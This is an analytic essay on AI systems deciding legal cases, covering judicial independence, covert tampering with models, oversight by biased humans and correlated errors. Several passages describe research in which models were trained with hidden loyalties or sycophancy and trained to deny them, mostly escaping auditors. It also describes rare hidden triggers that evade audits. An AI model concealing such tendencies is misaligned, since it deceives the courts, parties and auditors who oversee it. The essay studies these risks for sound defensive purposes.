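Dame Victoria Sharp, one of the most senior judges in England and Wales, describes in her speech *Without Fear or Favour* (2026) how a group of eminent doctors and academics wrote to a sentencing judge. They asked him not to imprison a woman who had pleaded guilty to taking poison to end her own pregnancy. Sharp's appeal court called the letter inappropriate but reduced and suspended the sentence for legal reasons set out in its judgment. The group got much of what it wanted, but anyone can read the judgment and check whether the law supported the court's decision.

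### One system, every case

These protections work partly because there are many judges. Suppose a ministry tries to control a court by phoning its 200 judges, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of reporting the call. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.9²⁰⁰, or less than one in a billion. If one AI system decides all the cases and the ministry needs help from only three engineers, each as likely as a judge to report it, the chance that nobody does is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. A government can put pressure on many human judges at once by firing some of them, as with the immigration courts, but it can hardly do that in secret.

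Nowotko, a legal scholar quoted in *Why a Human Court*, concludes that a court that uses AI to issue judgments "cannot be independent". Gentile writes in *AI in the courtroom and judicial independence* that a government might influence the data centres that hold judicial decisions, the choice of training data or the design of the algorithm. If the system's supplier is foreign, another state might do so. Courts would also need technicians to run the system, and Gentile thinks these technicians should have guarantees of independence too.

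In the Nevada appeals, a developer could train a system mostly on rulings from years when referees were strict. Someone at the agency could add a standing instruction to demand written proof of every excuse, which would make many honest workers lose. The company could change the model overnight, or whoever hosts it could run a different version from the one the state tested. Any of these changes would affect every later appeal, and the worker would see only what looked like an ordinary ruling.

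Sharp worries about a more gradual problem she calls "system capture", in which courts might come to depend on a few proprietary systems that companies update invisibly and judges can't inspect. She is talking mainly about decision aids, so her warning applies even if a human judge signs every ruling. She adds that a model bought by the executive "may, without impropriety, reflect executive priorities". The criminal courts that try serious cases in England and Wales had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, and a ministry under that pressure might sincerely prefer a system that settles disputes quickly. Parties who needed a full hearing would then do worse, even though nobody had tried to influence a judge.

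A government could also weaken AI judges openly. In *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy*, Winter (2022) expects the public to see AI courts as less legitimate than human ones. Legislatures would then have an excuse to write more and more specific laws, leaving the courts little discretion. Voters might even demand such laws, because they would blame politicians for the AI courts' unpopular rulings. Passing a law is a legitimate way to change how courts decide, so this wouldn't make any particular ruling less independent, but it would reduce the courts' ability to restrain the legislature.

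### Are human judges programmed too?

Górski's *Why a Human Court* argues that the case against AI judges would disqualify human judges too, because they are also shaped by other people, through their legal education, the databases they search and the prejudices they grew up with. Politicians help to choose judges in many countries, and the European courts accept this if enough safeguards protect the judges afterwards. Independence means freedom from undue interference in how a court decides a case. A minister who alters an AI model commits the same wrong as one who telephones a judge, so the remedy in both cases is to stop the minister.

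His argument is strongest when applied to a frozen system, one whose model and instructions nobody can alter. It has no job to lose and no family to threaten. A wish the minister forms after the freeze can affect the ruling only if it gets into the file. No human judge can guarantee the same. Sharp cites a 2025 survey of European judges. In half of the judiciaries surveyed, more than 10 percent of judges had experienced intimidation or threats.

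The comparison with education is weaker for a system that somebody can still change. A judge has had many teachers, who wanted different things and can't retrain the judge after a ruling they dislike. A developer can retrain a model after such a ruling, and can also train it towards a particular result, check whether the training worked, and try again if it didn't. Górski is right that training as such doesn't destroy independence, but a system's independence depends heavily on who controls it after its training and what they wanted from it.

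### Can anyone inspect an AI judge?

Górski also argues that AI could be more transparent than a human judge, because experts can check the data behind its judgments, whereas "no one can consult the mind of a human judge". The argument holds only if the developer publishes the data and experts can tell from it how the model will decide.

Experts find it hard to discover hidden tendencies in a model. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 concerning behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and trained them not to admit it. An AI investigator then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. One of the guesses was right in 35.5 percent of investigations using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58 percent using the best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the suspect model to continue.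 Tools for examining the model's internal activity helped less. The best tools added little when the models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then received the tougher of two kinds of training against confessing.

The investigator was a small model, and a stronger one might do better. But it also had an advantage over a court's auditor, who would not know whether there was anything to find.

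Researchers who study the inside of models have lowered their immediate ambitions. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand models fully to work that should help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change in 2025, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Lindsey also worries that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal less, because more capable models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. An AI judge's stated reasons might therefore omit what decided the case. Human judges' reasons can also omit this, as in the war-crimes experiment, where none of the judges mentioned sympathy.

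At present, the ability to run experiments on AI is a better argument for AI judges than the ability to inspect them. A tester can add a note to 1,000 old files saying that the minister hopes the worker will lose, run them all again and count how many rulings change. A tester who tried this on Judge C with fake telephone calls would probably get only one or two attempts before C became suspicious. But the experiment tests only influence that arrives as a message, so it can't show what the system would do after the minister's engineers had altered it.

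Even a simple program can be hard to check if the government owns it. Poland's Ministry of Justice built software that assigns cases to judges at random and kept its source code secret. A court refused one request to disclose the code because outsiders might use it to interfere with the draw, according to Sieć Obywatelska's *Mysterious random judge allocation algorithm*. Almost four years after the first requests, Poland's top administrative court ruled that the algorithm could count as public information, according to DELab's *Random Case Allocation System Algorithm as Public Information*. In 2025 the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, citing IT specialists, said that one person in the ministry had been able to decide which judge got which case (300Polityka's *Żurek* (2025)). If he is right, the ministry could use a system meant to protect judges to control them.

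An engineer at the foundation Moje Państwo points out that even if the ministry published the code, it might run a slightly different program or repeat the draw until it liked the result. He suggests also publishing the list of judges and taking the random numbers from a public source, such as the national lottery, so that anyone could repeat the calculation.

The dispute has reached the EU's Court of Justice in *Rowicz*. In March 2026 one of the court's advisers, Advocate General Spielmann, proposed that EU law allow random allocation by software if safeguards prevent arbitrary use and undue interference. His opinion doesn't bind the judges, who had not yet ruled when EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz* described it.

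### Choosing a model, choosing a result

A government that wants particular results may not need to alter a model, because the models on the market already differ. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes an experiment he ran with Matthew Krzus, in which five AI systems gave 158,388 recommendations about whether to break a contract. Suppose a carpenter has promised a table to one customer and then gets a much better offer from another. The carpenter could sell to the second customer, compensate the first in full and still make more money. Some legal scholars see nothing wrong with this, while others think it still wrongs the first customer.

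GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 71.3 percent, and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 percent. All the models correctly calculated when a breach would pay, so they probably differed in their values. When Rizner and Krzus told the models to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breach 24.4 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often, while GPT-5 stayed at 100 percent.

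The models were advising a client rather than deciding a lawsuit, and they might agree more closely if asked to apply contract law. But judges face similar questions of value whenever the law tells them to decide what is reasonable or fair. The accident case provides more direct evidence, because under Wyoming's rule GPT-4.1 always chose the wrong state's law and GPT-5 always chose the right one. An official who knew this could decide whether people like Parker got $250,000 or $750,000 by choosing which model to buy. An official who didn't know it and bought the cheaper model would also decide the amount, but unintentionally.

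Rizner suggests that companies that expect AI to play a part in their decisions could name a "model of record" in the contract. This is a fairly attractive option for two businesses, because when they sign, neither knows which will later want to get out of the contract. It works less well between a citizen and the state, because the state knows in advance which side it will usually be on and the citizen has rarely agreed to anything.

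### The supplier in the dock, and the party who won't give up

If Google dismissed a worker in Nevada and the worker claimed benefits, Google's own product would draft the decision. Google's interest in the case would be at least as direct as Mayor Pugh's in convicting Tumey. A human judge with such an interest steps aside and a colleague takes over. The state could likewise keep a second company's system for such cases.

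Switching to another supplier's system wouldn't help if every supplier had the same interest. Suppose authors sue an AI company for training its models on their books. The other suppliers probably trained their models in much the same way, so they would all want the authors to lose. The rule of necessity wouldn't justify using one of their systems, because the court could use a human judge.

An interest in the outcome doesn't prove that the system would favour its maker. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models to promote themselves, which shows that training can produce a similar bias, but not whether any commercial model would favour its maker in a lawsuit. A tester could check for this bias by replacing the company's name with a rival's and running the case again, although a model might recognise a well-known dispute from the facts.

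An AI judge also has to be independent of the people arguing in front of it. Another behaviour in AuditBench was excessive deference to users. The investigator identified it in only 17 of 64 attempts by ordinary questioning, but in 41 of 64 when it could read records of longer simulated conversations with the model. A system may keep its answer when a party first objects but change it later, so testing each question only once could miss the problem. The American Arbitration Association's system invites both sides to comment on its summaries of their cases, and such exchanges give a persistent party more chances to pressure the system.

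Good judges change their rulings when a party makes a good argument, so a tester has to keep the arguments the same and vary only how often or how forcefully the party repeats them. If the judge rules against the party after four repetitions but for it after a fifth, the party's persistence has decided the case. A court could reduce this risk by giving an AI judge each side's submissions once, in a fixed format, but the parties would then have less opportunity to correct mistakes.

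### Why a clean test record isn't enough

Suppose an AI judge decides every appeal correctly except those with some unusual feature, where it always favours the state. If the feature occurs in a share p of appeals, the chance that a random sample of n appeals contains none of them is

(1 − p)^n.

If p is one in 10,000 and the test covers 1,000 appeals, that chance is about 90 percent. The system would then have a perfect record, and the state could truthfully say that it was more than 99.9 percent accurate. A government might be quite happy with such a rare exception if it covered the few cases the government cared about most, such as challenges to an election.

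A larger test helps only if the feature appears in the test cases. If the feature is the name of a political party that doesn't exist yet, p is zero in any sample of old appeals, however large, so the test can't reveal the problem. Auditors can write artificial cases to search for hidden features, but they have to guess what to look for. The test also covers only the version the auditors examined, and an update can change how the system decides.

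Past rulings couldn't prove that Judge C had no secret loyalty either, but one judge's loyalty affects only that judge's cases. If a model has a hidden tendency, its copies have the same tendency in every courtroom that uses them, and an appeal to another copy would offer little protection.

### Safeguards for an AI judge

The judiciary could choose and buy the system instead of a ministry. This would prevent the government from picking a model for its tendency to favour the state. But the judges would still depend on the supplier and on whoever provides their budget. Sharp cites a House of Lords committee's finding that government funding for the courts and tribunals service was 21 percent lower in real terms in 2019–20 than in 2010–11. A court short of money may have to accept the supplier's terms.

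Freezing each version would prevent hidden updates and is the nearest equivalent to secure tenure, but it wouldn't remove anything the developer had already put in. The court also has to update the system when the law changes, as it did when the Kansas Supreme Court struck down the cap on damages. Updating only on fixed dates, with new tests each time, would make it harder to slip in a change because of a particular case. The contract for the system would also need protection, because a government that can cancel it after an unwelcome ruling can in effect dismiss the judge.

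A court could publish the system's instructions, so that a worker's lawyer could see and challenge a rule that demanded written proof of every excuse. But Rizner and Krzus found that the same instruction moved two models in opposite directions, so the parties couldn't predict the rulings from the instructions alone. They would also need proof that the court had used the published instructions. They could rerun their case on an identical copy of the system, but this check works only if the system always gives the same answer to the same file, which GPT-4o didn't do in the war-crimes appeal.

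If the parties have a copy of the AI judge, a wealthy employer could test hundreds of versions of its argument on it and file the one that wins. The Polish court's fear that outsiders would exploit a published algorithm was perhaps excessive for a random draw, but it is reasonable for an AI judge. A court might therefore allow reruns only after the ruling, or only by an auditor.

Outside auditors could confidentially examine the model and its training data. AuditBench suggests that, with current methods, they would miss many hidden tendencies. The auditors would also need to be independent. Gentile complained that a draft of the EU's AI Act set no independence requirements for the bodies that would certify systems for use in courts.

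A court could also buy systems from several suppliers and assign cases to them by a random draw that the public can check. This would limit how much any one company could influence, much as random assignment does with human judges. It would not help against a tendency that all the models share, and parties with identical cases might get different results depending on the draw.

With these safeguards in place, an AI judge could be more independent than some human judges are now. An immigration judge whom the government can dismiss is probably easier to control than a frozen system that an independent court owns and tests. But a judge with life tenure, protected pay and randomly assigned cases is much harder to control than a system that a company can update overnight, which is what courts would get if they bought AI as an ordinary commercial service.

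## Do people's own biases disqualify them from overseeing automated decisions?

A court or agency that buys a commercial AI system will probably promise that a person checks its rulings. In Nevada, that person is the referee who signs the draft. But a state may want such a system partly because people are biased, and the referee is a person too. Even experienced federal judges seem to have been swayed by a defendant's remorse in the war-crimes experiment. This suggests an objection to human oversight:

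1. People are biased, often more so than the automated systems they would oversee.
2. An overseer should be no worse at deciding than the system they oversee.
3. Therefore, people should not oversee automated decisions.

The evidence for premise 1 is fairly strong for bail decisions but hardly exists for disputed testimony. Premise 2 is weak whatever the task, because people can notice mistakes in tasks they can't do themselves, as when a passenger who has never learned to drive sees that the driver is about to go through a red light.

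### The Awful Human Argument

In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, the legal scholars Solove and Matsumi use the term "Awful Human Argument" for the claim that people often decide so badly that machines would do better. People usually use this argument to support letting machines decide. The objection to human oversight goes further, because it would also stop people from checking the machines.

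Solove and Matsumi reply that machines decide differently from people, so comparing the two is like comparing "apples and oranges, not rotten apples to fresh ones". A program learns from data that people collected in a biased society. Its designers can stop it from using race or sex, but it may then disfavour some other trait, such as height. It also applies any bias to far more cases than one person could decide. People are still involved, because they chose the program's data, goals and tests, and Solove and Matsumi therefore compare such programs to the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine with a person hidden inside.

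This reply weakens premise 1, since a system can have biases of its own that are harder to see, but it doesn't show that people are less biased. Part of it is also out of date. Solove and Matsumi, writing in 2024 largely about tools that calculate risk scores, said that machines couldn't make value judgements. In Rizner's contract experiment, however, language models gave answers for or against breaking a promise, so it now matters more whose values a model applies.

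Solove and Matsumi don't defend human overseers either. They also reject the "Better Together Argument", that people decide better with a machine's help than alone, because people tend to defer to the machine or to depart from its output in the wrong cases. They conclude that good decisions depend on good humans. Someone who makes the objection could agree and add that there aren't enough good humans.

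### How a less accurate person can help

Suppose an AI system is right in 90 of every 100 appeals, a referee is right in 80, and their errors are independent. If the referee's view always prevails, accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent, so the objection holds in this case.

But the state could have the referee decide each appeal without seeing the system's answer, and send only the disagreements to a second referee. Out of 100 appeals, the system and the first referee are both right in 72 and both wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, which include 8 of the system's 10 errors. If the second referee is also right 80 percent of the time, he or she decides about 21 of those 26 correctly, and overall accuracy rises from 90 to 92.8 percent. Two referees who are each less accurate than the system can therefore improve its results. If each were right less than 75 percent of the time, though,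 this arrangement would do worse than the system alone.

Bias can even make an overseer more useful. If the system's errors all hurt workers and the overseer's errors all hurt employers, they never make the same mistake, so every error produces a disagreement that somebody can investigate. A less biased overseer who sometimes wrongly refused the same workers as the system would miss those errors.

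### Condorcet's theorem and shared bias

The arrangement with two referees amounts to a majority vote among three decision-makers, so Condorcet's theorem helps to explain why it works. When three judges are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are right is

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896.

Adding more judges raises the figure further, but adding copies of one system doesn't if they all err on the same cases.

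| Number of votes | Judges who are each 80% accurate, with independent errors | Identical copies of a 90% accurate system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 90% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 90% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 90% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 90% |

The theorem requires that judges make independent errors and are right more often than not. When both conditions hold, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the panel grows, as Kohli (2026) notes in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. The simplest version also assumes that all voters are equally accurate and that the question has two possible answers, one of them right, so it doesn't cover a choice among several reasonable penalties.

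A bias that the judges share can violate both conditions at once. Suppose workers truthfully say in their appeals that they missed shifts because of migraines, and each referee believes such a worker only 30 percent of the time. A majority of five referees would then reach the right result in only 16 percent of these appeals, compared with 30 percent for a single referee.

Now suppose the state trains a system to predict how its referees usually rule. The system will learn to refuse all 100 workers. If the state appoints the same referees to oversee it, they will still object in about 30 cases, because they are inconsistent. Solove and Matsumi similarly say that inconsistent bias does less harm than consistent bias. But if every referee always disbelieved people with migraines, none would object. The most worrying overseer is therefore one whose biases match the system's, which is quite likely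 if the system learned from the overseer's own profession.

### Would a second AI be a better overseer?

If people are too biased, a state could have one AI system check another. Several recent studies have found that different companies' models make many of the same mistakes, so a model from another company may not be a much better check than a copy of the same one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

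Kohli asked nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. To estimate how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli used the formula

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth about 2.2 votes. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, when independent voters with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. The best single model scored 71.8 percent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time. Human panels were worth about twice as many votes, though Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people, which may flatter humans.

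The same thing happens with legal questions. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote scored only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent.

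People's errors overlap with a model's somewhat less than another model's errors do. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) recruited 416 people online to judge 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of models from Anthropic and Google. On 12.7 percent of all items, groups of three people were right and Anthropic's model was wrong.

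A correlation of 0.41 is still high enough to matter. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers make the same error. If their error rates are a and b and the correlation is ρ, both are wrong with probability

ab + ρ√(a(1 − a))√(b(1 − b)).

This comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ for the system that errs in 10 percent of appeals and the referee who errs in 20 percent. In every 100 appeals, the referee misses 2 of the system's 10 errors if their errors are independent, but about 7 if the correlation is 0.41. With that correlation, overall accuracy is 89.8 percent, slightly below the system's 90 percent alone, even if the second referee still gets 80 percent of the disagreements right. The formula also explains why Gorbett and colleagues gained so little by pairing models from different developers. In one of their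 tests, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, because that share also depends on each model's own error rate.

These findings give only modest support to human overseers. Shi and colleagues' study did not involve judges or lawsuits, and none of the methods it tested for choosing between the human and AI answers beat the better of the two on average. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) found that combining the two added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and model errors were strongly correlated in forecasting. So premise 2 is false as a general rule, but a state that relies on people to catch errors needs evidence that they catch ones the AI misses.

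It also matters whether the person decides before seeing the system's answer. On items that Anthropic's model got wrong, Shi and colleagues' groups were right 36.7 percent of the time on their own, but only 20.6 percent of the time when the model suggested possible answers. The Nevada referee starts from a finished draft, so the referee's errors will probably overlap more with the system's. A referee may also take agreement with the draft as independent confirmation, a mistake that *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls correlation neglect. If the referee and the system misread a warning letter in the same way, the draft will make the referee more confident in the mistake.

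### Should machines have to meet higher standards than people?

People often want an AI system to pass bias tests and explain how it works, but rarely ask the same of a referee. Behavioral Scientist's *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence* satirizes this by imagining that algorithms already make most decisions and that humans are a risky new technology. It recommends not using human decision-makers until they are less biased, more consistent and easier to interpret. As an example of human inconsistency, when pathologists assessed the same biopsy twice, the correlation between their two ratings was only 0.63.

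Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, make a serious version of this argument. The reasons people give for a decision don't reveal the mental process that produced it. People may leave out hunches and first impressions, and they sometimes invent reasons afterwards. We still accept a judge's reasons without asking how the judge's brain works. Zerilli and colleagues think we should generally want the same kind of explanation from a machine, one that gives the considerations for and against the decision rather than describing the machine's internal structure. They support a right to an explanation, but think some proposals hold machines to a higher standard than any person could meet.

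Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard. Their example is the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. We could say that the plane's stability system "believed" the plane was climbing and therefore "decided" to push its nose down. We accept that kind of explanation from people, but it leaves out the design fault, which was the system's heavy reliance on a single sensor. Engineers had to examine the design to find it.

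Günther and Kasirzadeh give two reasons for holding machines to a higher standard than people. Engineers can often explain a machine's design, whereas nobody can yet explain in detail how a brain produces a decision. We can also redesign a machine more easily than a person, which makes us more responsible for what it does. They treat the higher standard as a default that other considerations can override, for example if it would stop people from using a very valuable but opaque system.

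The claim about explaining designs is weaker for large language models, because investigators in AuditBench often failed to find the models' hidden tendencies. The argument from responsibility doesn't depend on being able to inspect the system. An agency that can change a system's instructions overnight is more responsible for the system's rulings the next day than for a referee's upbringing. It is therefore reasonable to test the system more strictly than the referee, even though the referee is also biased and opaque. But the agency chose the referee too, and it could test its referees by giving them old files with deliberate mistakes in the drafts and seeing which mistakes they miss.

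The double-standard debate also concerns what counts as bias. Critics of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether offenders will reoffend, pointed out that it wrongly rated black offenders as high-risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that fairness requires calibration, meaning a given score should correspond to the same probability of reoffending in every group.

A calibrated program can still have very different error rates in two groups. Suppose that, in both groups, 60 percent of the people rated high-risk reoffend, as do 10 percent of those rated low-risk. In the first group of 100 people, 50 will reoffend, and the program rates 80 as high-risk. In the second group of 100, 20 will reoffend, and it rates 20 as high-risk. Among people who won't reoffend, 64 percent of those in the first group get a high-risk rating (32 of 50), compared with 10 percent in the second (8 of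 80).

In *Algorithmic and Non-Algorithmic Fairness*, Lippert-Rasmussen (2024) mostly recommends judging algorithms by the standards we use for human decisions, rather than the reverse. Suppose that, because of past discrimination, more men than women are qualified for a job, and an employer rates everybody with the same imperfect test. A man with a given score will then be more likely to be qualified than a woman with that score. Calibrating the scores would mean lowering the women's scores, and he sees no reason of fairness to do that. If uncalibrated scores are fair in hiring, and courts are no different from employers in this respect, such scores can be fair in sentencing too. He is confident that our view of algorithms should match our view of human hiring, but less sure how to resolve the conflict with the intuition that uncalibrated sentencing scores are unfair.

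### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine

If people object to an automated decision because it may be wrong or biased, the state could improve the machine instead of adding a person. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible reasons for a right to have a human decide:

- human decisions might be more accurate overall
- people might need a human in order to take part in the decision and receive reasons
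- machines might fail to reason properly or to treat people as individuals
- automated decisions might harm society more widely

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, concludes that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision. He proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. It would apply to decisions that governments make in large numbers and with plenty of past data, such as those about welfare and bail. He excludes many of the questions that courts now settle by trial. He seems to mean more by "well-calibrated" than equal probabilities for equal scores, since he wants the right to address privacy and due process as well as discrimination. Courts would still have to choose a measure of fairness, and Lippert-Rasmussen's argument suggests that they shouldn't assume calibration between groups is always the right one.

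The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises Huq's argument that machines' errors are no reason to prefer people unless those errors are harder to correct than people's. The argument is persuasive when the aim is to reduce wrong decisions across thousands of cases. It is also a good answer to anyone who wants to add a biased reviewer without checking whether the results improve.

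Huq's right would still need overseers to decide whether the machine is good enough. But they would study its overall record rather than individual appeals, so some of their biases would matter less. An auditor who dislikes casino workers can still read a table showing that the system wrongly refuses 15 percent of them and 3 percent of everyone else. The auditor's bias could, however, affect which groups the table includes or which past rulings count as correct.

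### Oversight for other reasons than accuracy

The objection from bias also assumes that the purpose of oversight is to improve decisions. Another purpose is to check whoever controls the system. Suppose an official secretly instructs the system to demand written proof of every excuse. If each of 20 referees has an independent 10 percent chance of noticing and reporting the change, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will. A referee who is unfair to young workers could still notice that the system had become much harsher. Referees with many kinds of bias can therefore still provide this check, but not if they share the official's bias. If they all think that most workers lie, they will see the extra refusals as an improvement. The check also fails if the agency can dismiss anyone who complains, though the problem then is the referees' lack of independence rather than their bias.

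Another purpose of human oversight is to have someone answerable for the decision, who must explain it and can face consequences if it was wrong. A biased person can be answerable, and naming who is responsible helps with Solove and Matsumi's worry that machines hide the people behind them. An article on Verfassungsblog argues for keeping the ordinary human standard of explanation, so that the agency stays fully responsible for its decisions and people can question them in ordinary language. But answerability doesn't require a referee to review every case, because the head of the agency could answer for the system as a whole. It is also unfair to blame referees for mistakes in a draft if they have no time to read the file or no real power to change the draft.

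The worker also needs a way to contest the decision. Huq retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman wrongly refused federal housing assistance because of an automated background check. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into it. Someone in Taylor's position needs to be able to object that the system has the wrong facts, and others need to be able to object that the rule doesn't suit their case. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes a right to make the second objection and would assess such rules by how far they individualise decisions, how uncertain they are and how much harm they may cause.

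A right to a well-calibrated machine might not have helped Taylor, since even a very good system makes some mistakes. But Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* warns that individual appeals can make overall results worse. In its example, a system grades students, and wealthy parents appeal low grades their children deserved. Suppose the system gets 40 of 1,000 grades wrong. If biased reviewers fix 8 of those but wrongly raise 30 correct ones, 62 grades are now wrong.

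The reviewer's bias therefore matters more here than for the other two purposes. An appeal does little for a worker with migraines if the reviewer never believes people with migraines, even if that reviewer judges other cases very well. The state could reduce this risk by letting workers ask for a different reviewer and measuring how often each reviewer overrides the system for different groups of workers.

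## Does human review make automated decisions better?

The biased reviewers of school grades fixed 8 mistakes and made 30 new ones. Unbiased reviewers can also introduce mistakes, because anyone who can overrule a decision can overrule a correct one. A state that adds human review needs to know how often its reviewers fix mistakes and how often they make new ones.

### When do overrides help?

Take a decision with only two possible results, such as allowing or refusing a benefit appeal, and assume that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Let e be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong. Let h be the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer overturns, and f the share of right decisions that the reviewer overturns. With only two possible results, overturning a wrong decision makes it right, and overturning a right one makes it wrong. Out of N decisions, the reviewer corrects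 N × e × h and spoils N × (1 − e) × f, so review reduces the number of mistakes only if

e × h > (1 − e) × f.

In other words, more than half of the overrides have to be right.

If a system decides 1,000 appeals and e is 5 percent, it makes 50 wrong decisions and 950 right ones. A reviewer who overturns 40 percent of the wrong ones corrects 20. If the reviewer also overturns 3 percent of the right ones, that adds 28.5 mistakes, and the total rises from 50 to 58.5. If the reviewer overturns only 1 percent of the right ones, that adds 9.5, and the total falls to 39.5. Review can therefore increase the number of mistakes even when the reviewer leaves 97 percent of the right decisions alone.

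Rearranging the condition gives h/f > (1 − e)/e, so the reviewer has to be more discriminating as the system improves.

| System's error rate (e) | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | h must exceed f by a factor of | Highest tolerable f if h is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 50 | 19 | 2.1% |
| 2% | 20 | 49 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 0.4% |

Improving the system can therefore make a helpful reviewer harmful. The reviewer with an f of 1 percent helps when the system errs in 5 percent of cases. When the system errs in 1 percent, the same reviewer corrects 4 wrong decisions per 1,000 but changes 9.9 correct ones to wrong ones.

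The condition is less strict if the reviewer's corrections prevent the worse kind of mistake. If referees review only refusals, each correction prevents a wrong refusal and each spoiled decision creates a wrong award. When 50 of 1,000 refusals are wrong, the reviewer who corrects 20 and spoils 28.5 does more good than harm if a wrong refusal is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrong award. A wrong refusal is probably that much worse for someone who has just lost a job.

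### Noticing mistakes and acting on them

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses review with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a signal from noise. The theory separates two traits of the reviewer that together determine h and f. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong decisions from right ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports a mistake for a given amount of evidence. Benk and Miller (2026) use the same distinction to study how interface design changes the amount of evidence people want before they act.

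In the simplest version of the theory, each decision looks more or less suspicious to the reviewer, who overturns every decision above some threshold of suspicion. The suspicion levels of right decisions form a bell curve, and those of wrong decisions form another bell curve with the same width but a higher centre. Sensitivity is the distance between the two centres, measured in standard deviations. An h of 40 percent with an f of 3 percent implies a sensitivity of about 1.6.

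This reviewer does harm when the system errs in 5 percent of cases, but would do more good than harm with a higher threshold. The best threshold lowers f to about 0.4 percent and h to 16 percent, so the reviewer corrects 8 decisions in 1,000 and spoils about 4. A state could achieve this just by telling referees to leave a draft alone unless they are nearly certain that it is wrong. But the gain is only 4 decisions in 1,000, and if the system erred in 1 percent of cases, even the best threshold would gain less than one decision in 10,000 appeals. To gain much more, the state would need reviewers who are better at noticing mistakes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists things that make people worse at noticing them, including badly designed screens, too little time, and lapses of attention, motivation or training. Nevada expects a referee to need 10 to 30 minutes, which may be too little time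 to find a document that the tool missed.

Langer and colleagues extend the theory to unfair decisions, which reviewers can detect only after someone has chosen a standard of fairness. Even then, unfairness may not be visible in a single file. If a system wrongly refuses casino workers more often than others, each refusal may look reasonable to the referee who reviews it.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

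The best field evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decide soon after an arrest whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of a risk score with real judges. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate the risk that someone will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and court staff gave the judge the score and recommendation only in even-numbered cases.

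A preprint by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reports on 1,891 cases from the trial's first year. The formula recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases. Judges required it in 25.2 percent of cases when they didn't see the recommendation and 25.6 percent when they did. They went against the recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases where they saw it, and were more lenient in 162 of those.

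As in New York, nobody knows what would have happened if the judges had decided differently, but the random assignment partly solves this problem. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. If 10 more of those people got a signature release in one group than in the other, about 10 fewer of them faced cash bail there. Researchers can therefore estimate the difference between the groups' error rates without knowing either rate.

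Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found no significant difference in accuracy between judges who had the score and judges who didn't. They also estimated that the formula alone would have required cash bail needlessly more often than either group of judges did. So human review improved on the formula's decisions, at least in this respect, but the judges did about as well without the formula.

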